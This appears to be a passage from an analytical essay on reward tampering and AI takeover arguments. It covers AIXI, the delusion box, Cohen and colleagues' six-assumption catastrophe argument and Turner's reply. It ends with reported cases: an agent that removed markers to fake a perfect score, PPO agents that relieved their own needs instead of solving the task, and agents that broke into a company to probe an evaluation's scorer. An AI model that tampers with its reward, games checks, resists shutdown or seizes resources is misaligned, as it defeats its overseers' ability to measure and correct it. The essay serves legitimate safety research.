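Yudkowsky concludes that people who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are confused about the problem itself. He thinks AI safety is still at Poe's stage, since nobody knows how to write a program that would be a "nice AI" even on an impossibly large computer.

Yudkowsky also describes how the method can go wrong. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes are harder to catch. A theorist may use a symbol for "the ideal goodness of a chess move" without explaining how to calculate it, or may assume away the difficulty. For example, an agent that can simulate its successor exactly can easily decide whether to trust it, but the agent has to be larger than the successor, so the solution is useless for self-improvement. He regards a paper that was very easy to write as a warning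 sign.

Yudkowsky's argument does not account for training, which can find solutions that designers do not understand. Engineers have trained networks to recognize faces and hold conversations without being able to state a program for either task, even one for an infinitely fast computer. His position is stronger for safety than for ability, because designers can observe whether a network recognizes faces, but they may need to know how a superintelligence will behave in situations they cannot test first.

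Yudkowsky considers AIXI a turning point because it was the first complete specification of an agent with unlimited computing power, which let researchers point to an exact design and show how its goals would differ from those of its makers.

### The delusion box

*Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control the channel that delivers its reward. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Ring and Orseau examined the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) for four kinds of agent patterned on AIXI. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its input from the world with anything it chooses.

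The first agent maximizes reward. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and *r* the average reward it could earn honestly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting the box to deliver the maximum reward is worth more than *P* per step. Ignoring the box is worth at most *P* · *r* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn the maximum in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

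P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5, it uses the box as soon as it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The second agent has a goal but judges success only by its observations, and the value of success halves with each step of delay. Suppose building a wall takes ten steps and using the box to produce convincing images of one takes three. The wall is worth 2⁻¹⁰, and the images are worth 2⁻³ if the box works, so the agent tries the box once it assigns a probability above 1/128 to the box working.

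The third agent, whose goal is to predict its observations correctly, can set the box to produce an endless sequence of 0s and never make another mistake. Only the fourth, which seeks knowledge, has a reason to leave the box alone. Its goal is to rule out hypotheses about the world, and data it has written itself cannot rule out any about what lies beyond the box.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the code can either stay as it is or turn into a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and sets the box to zero. With the box switched on, the reward-maximizing agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as its code is intact, so it acts exactly like an agent whose only purpose is to survive. The goal-seeking agent has to watch for threats, which interferes with its use of the box, so it may first look for safety. Ring and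 Orseau suggest that it could do this by hiding, eliminating threats, or negotiating.

These results depend on strong conditions. The result about survival, for example, applies to an agent that already knows its environment. Most of the results are also less rigorous than theorems, so Ring and Orseau call them "statements" supported by "arguments". They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an AGI, since it behaves as designed. But an agent that values only knowledge could behave as designed and still be dangerous, because it might learn a great deal from harmful experiments on people.

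Hibbard proposed a different remedy in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. His agent calculates utility from its model of the world rather than from its observations. If its goal is for people to be healthy, it can predict that switching on the box would leave sick people sick, so it has no reason to do so. The agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard replied that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard's remedy removes the incentive to fake observations, but designers still have to specify which features of the agent's model count as healthy people, and the model will change as the agent learns.

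*AIXIjs* (2017), a collection of demonstrations that run in a web browser, includes a small version of the problem. An agent moves around a grid where one tile lets it modify its own sensors so that every reward reads as about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the software handles safely. The demonstration illustrates the argument, but it is not independent evidence that real systems would find such a shortcut, because the programmers put the tile there.

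### From tampering to catastrophe

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent would learn about the box. In their 2022 paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to show why an advanced agent would look for such an opportunity, and what would happen to people if it did.

Cohen explained their main example in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly reports how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The example deliberately removes the problem of defining "good". The agent still has to learn what its reward depends on, and its experience fits two hypotheses equally well. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera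 sees.

The argument has six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
3. It is unlikely to start with a strong bias towards the goal its designers intended and against the goal of controlling the physical signal.
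4. An experiment to tell these two goals apart costs little, whichever goal is correct.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, the achievement is probably possible for an agent with enough kinds of action available.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead to tampering. The agent can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera and see what reward it gets. Suppose it has 10,000 steps left, earns 0.6 per step, and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%. By trying the card, the agent loses at most one step's reward, or 0.6. If the camera hypothesis is correct, the card will earn an extra 0.4 in every later step, or about 4,000 in total. One percent of that is 40, so the experiment is well worth trying. It will confirm the camera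 hypothesis, because the agent does receive whatever the camera reads.

The last two assumptions lead from tampering to catastrophe. An agent that has covered the camera can still lose its reward if someone removes the card, cuts the power or damages the computer. It can reduce these risks by taking control of its surroundings, and it can always use more energy to do so because no amount of protection eliminates them. People need some of the same energy. Under the fifth assumption, the agent can probably find a way to take it, and under the sixth, it would probably win the resulting conflict. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would leave people no energy for things like growing food.

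This argument is conditional, not a theorem about machines in general. Its last two assumptions are broad judgments about what is possible, and physical limits or a lack of time for experiments could make them false in a particular case. Cohen also restricts the argument to agents capable enough to take over the world, and does not expect a human-level system to be an existential danger except by helping to create something more advanced.

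Cohen estimated the risk in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The essay gives laws a 20% chance of preventing such agents. It adds 15% for prevention by groups acting without full legal authority who use a dangerously advanced AI, and 13% for such groups acting without one. It adds another 3% for the possibility that nobody is careless and 10% for the possibility that at least one assumption fails in every dangerous agent. The total is a 61% chance of survival and a 39% chance of catastrophe. Cohen describes these figures as deliberately optimistic. They are his personal judgments, and the journal's review of the original paper did not cover them.

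Designers might reduce this danger by building an agent that cares only about its very next reward, since it would have little reason to spend years securing the camera. Cohen also discusses risk-averse agents, agents that imitate people, and agents that infer goals from human behavior. More generally, Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose, which is one reason to extend the theory to goals other than reward.

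### Do trained networks pursue reward?

AIXI maximizes expected reward by definition, but a trained network need not do so. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward is better understood as a signal that changes the network during training, and that this process does not automatically give the network the goal of receiving reward. When an action leads to a reward, the training program strengthens the computations that produced the action. A network rewarded for reaching coins may come to pursue coins, or to run to the right if the coins were always on that side.

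If Turner is right, we cannot infer from AIXI's behavior that a trained system will cover the camera. People can believe a drug would be intensely pleasurable and still refuse it because they care about their work and families. Similarly, a network could understand how its reward works without trying to maximize it.

Cohen replies by imagining an agent that keeps encountering unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to try things, observe what earns points, form a theory of where the points come from and act on that theory. This amounts to pursuing reward deliberately, whatever the agent's deeper reason. An agent that succeeds in a wide variety of environments must be able to pursue reward this way, and Cohen sees no reason for it to do so only in games. He also rejects the comparison with people, arguing that humans have many inborn instincts, so their lack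 of interest in stimulating their own brains is weak evidence about a system whose goals come only from reward.

The thought experiment shows that a capable agent must be able to investigate the source of its reward, but not that it would cheat. A person playing a new game also works out how to score, but may have no interest in editing the score file. When cheating is impossible, an agent that wants to play well and one that wants reward by any means earn the same reward, so training under those conditions does not determine which goal a system will have when cheating becomes possible. Cohen's third assumption is therefore the main point of disagreement, and settling it requires evidence about how particular kinds of training generalize.

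Turner's view is also only partly reassuring. His essay includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want control of its reward button anyway, if only to stop further training from changing its values. A system with a goal other than reward could then behave much like the agent in Cohen's argument.

The comparison with AIXI is even looser for language models, which learn mostly by predicting text. They may get many of their tendencies from human writing, and the six assumptions do not cover how those tendencies would interact with later training on reward.

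### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* in 2010, while he was an advisor to the institute, which had sponsored some of his early work. The Scary Idea is that building an advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will probably cause human extinction.

As Goertzel reconstructed the reasoning in the essay, an AGI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very quickly and become superhuman. Like the vast majority of possible minds, it would have goals that do not fit human values, which are complex and fragile. It would therefore not make people happy or keep them around. Goertzel thought the argument made sense given its premises, which he did not accept.

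Goertzel's main objection is that theory about arbitrary minds reveals little about the minds people will actually make. Almost every arrangement of an aircraft's parts would be unable to fly, but engineers do not arrange the parts at random. AGI designers will similarly choose an architecture, decide what the system experiences and teach it while it is still limited. He expects the system's values to take shape during this process.

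Goertzel also questioned what a proof of safety could mean. As with the Gödel machine, a proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and someone has to judge whether those assumptions are reasonable. His criticism is fair, but it does not show that an unproven system is safe.

Goertzel did not deny that there were risks. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he and Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's director, began discussing their differences by agreeing that humanity is on a risky course in general. In his May 2026 debate with Shapira, Goertzel said he had come to think that beneficial superintelligence might be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself, a view that implies delay is dangerous too.

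Shapira pressed Goertzel on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He called the idea "very dishonest and misleading". He thinks a superintelligence may well converge on compassionate values even if it starts out "kind of nasty", though he said he had tried to convince himself of this and had not quite managed to. Without that convergence, his optimism depends on people raising the system well.

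The debate summarizes this part of his position as "Alignment Is Just Good Parenting". Cohen's reply to Turner helps identify a weakness in this comparison. Children are born with instincts that make them responsive to other people, so parents do not create their values from nothing. A machine has no such instincts unless its designers or its training data supply something equivalent. Models trained on human writing may acquire some of this, but nobody knows how reliably it would survive as they rewrote themselves.

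The other difficulty is that developers may not have time to learn from their mistakes. Engineers learned to build safe aircraft partly by investigating crashes, which they could do because each crash left most people alive. *The Problem* argues that it would be "lethally dangerous" to build a superintelligence with the wrong goals. If so, the first serious failure could leave nobody alive to learn from it. Goertzel expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take only months, which would leave little time to raise a system slowly and correct its values.

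A builder can answer that smaller failures will come first. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recent incidents have disproved the old fear of a sudden jump from harmless AI to AI that could cause human extinction. It cites several "warning shots" that did no catastrophic damage but drew interest from AI companies and governments. These incidents show that some dangerous behavior appears early enough to study, but they cannot rule out a sudden jump at a higher level of ability. A system that recognized the advantage of waiting might also give no warning.

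### What trained systems have done

Experiments now provide some evidence about tampering, though they cover several kinds of behavior. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulating the process that measures reward, and treats it as one form of reward hacking. Ordinary reward hacking leaves the measurement alone and exploits a badly chosen target, like Hutter's elevator program that never lets anyone out. Designers can fix a bad target by specifying the reward more carefully, but to prevent wireheading they have to keep the system from controlling the reward signal.

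In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments of 2025, one agent tampered with a measurement, earning a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed its invented results. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested tampering more systematically. It used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train agents with a reward modeled on bodily needs. Like relief from hunger, the reward had a limit, which capped what the agents could gain by tampering. However, they could still relieve their needs directly without doing the task.

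In both tasks tested, the agents did that, finishing with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it would have earned the highest possible reward at every setting the experimenters checked. Giving the agents a signal that they could fill themselves worked worse than giving them no such signal. When the experimenters added a small penalty for filling it, the agents went back to solving the task.

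This result supports the formalists' warning but not their explanation. Ring and Orseau's agent uses the delusion box because that earns the most reward, but in this experiment an ideal reward maximizer would have solved the task. The trained agents tampered anyway, presumably because training reinforced an easy source of relief before they had learned something better. Turner's account fits this well. Designers therefore cannot assume a system is safe merely because tampering would not be the best strategy. The remedy came from the builders' method of changing a system and running it again.

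In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed motivated mainly by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked. This is closer to Cohen's first assumption, because investigating a scorer involves forming hypotheses about where success comes from. It does not show that the agents valued a high score for its own sake, since they might have investigated the scorer to pursue some other goal that their training had produced.

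These cases support the prediction that trained systems will sometimes interfere with measurements or investigate them in ways their designers did not intend. They do not settle the dispute between Cohen and Turner, because the PPO agents could tamper with their own signal during training, which may have taught them to do it. A better test would be to train a system where tampering was impossible, then give it an unfamiliar way to tamper, with no further training. If it tampered even at the expense of the task, that would be stronger evidence that it had learned to pursue reward.

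No experiment has tested the claim that a reward-seeking machine would use all available energy to protect its reward. Researchers can look for early signs, such as attempts to avoid shutdown, in systems they can contain. But a full test of Cohen and colleagues' last two assumptions would require a machine that could defeat the people running the test. Testing whether a superintelligence keeps the values its makers taught it would carry the same risk.
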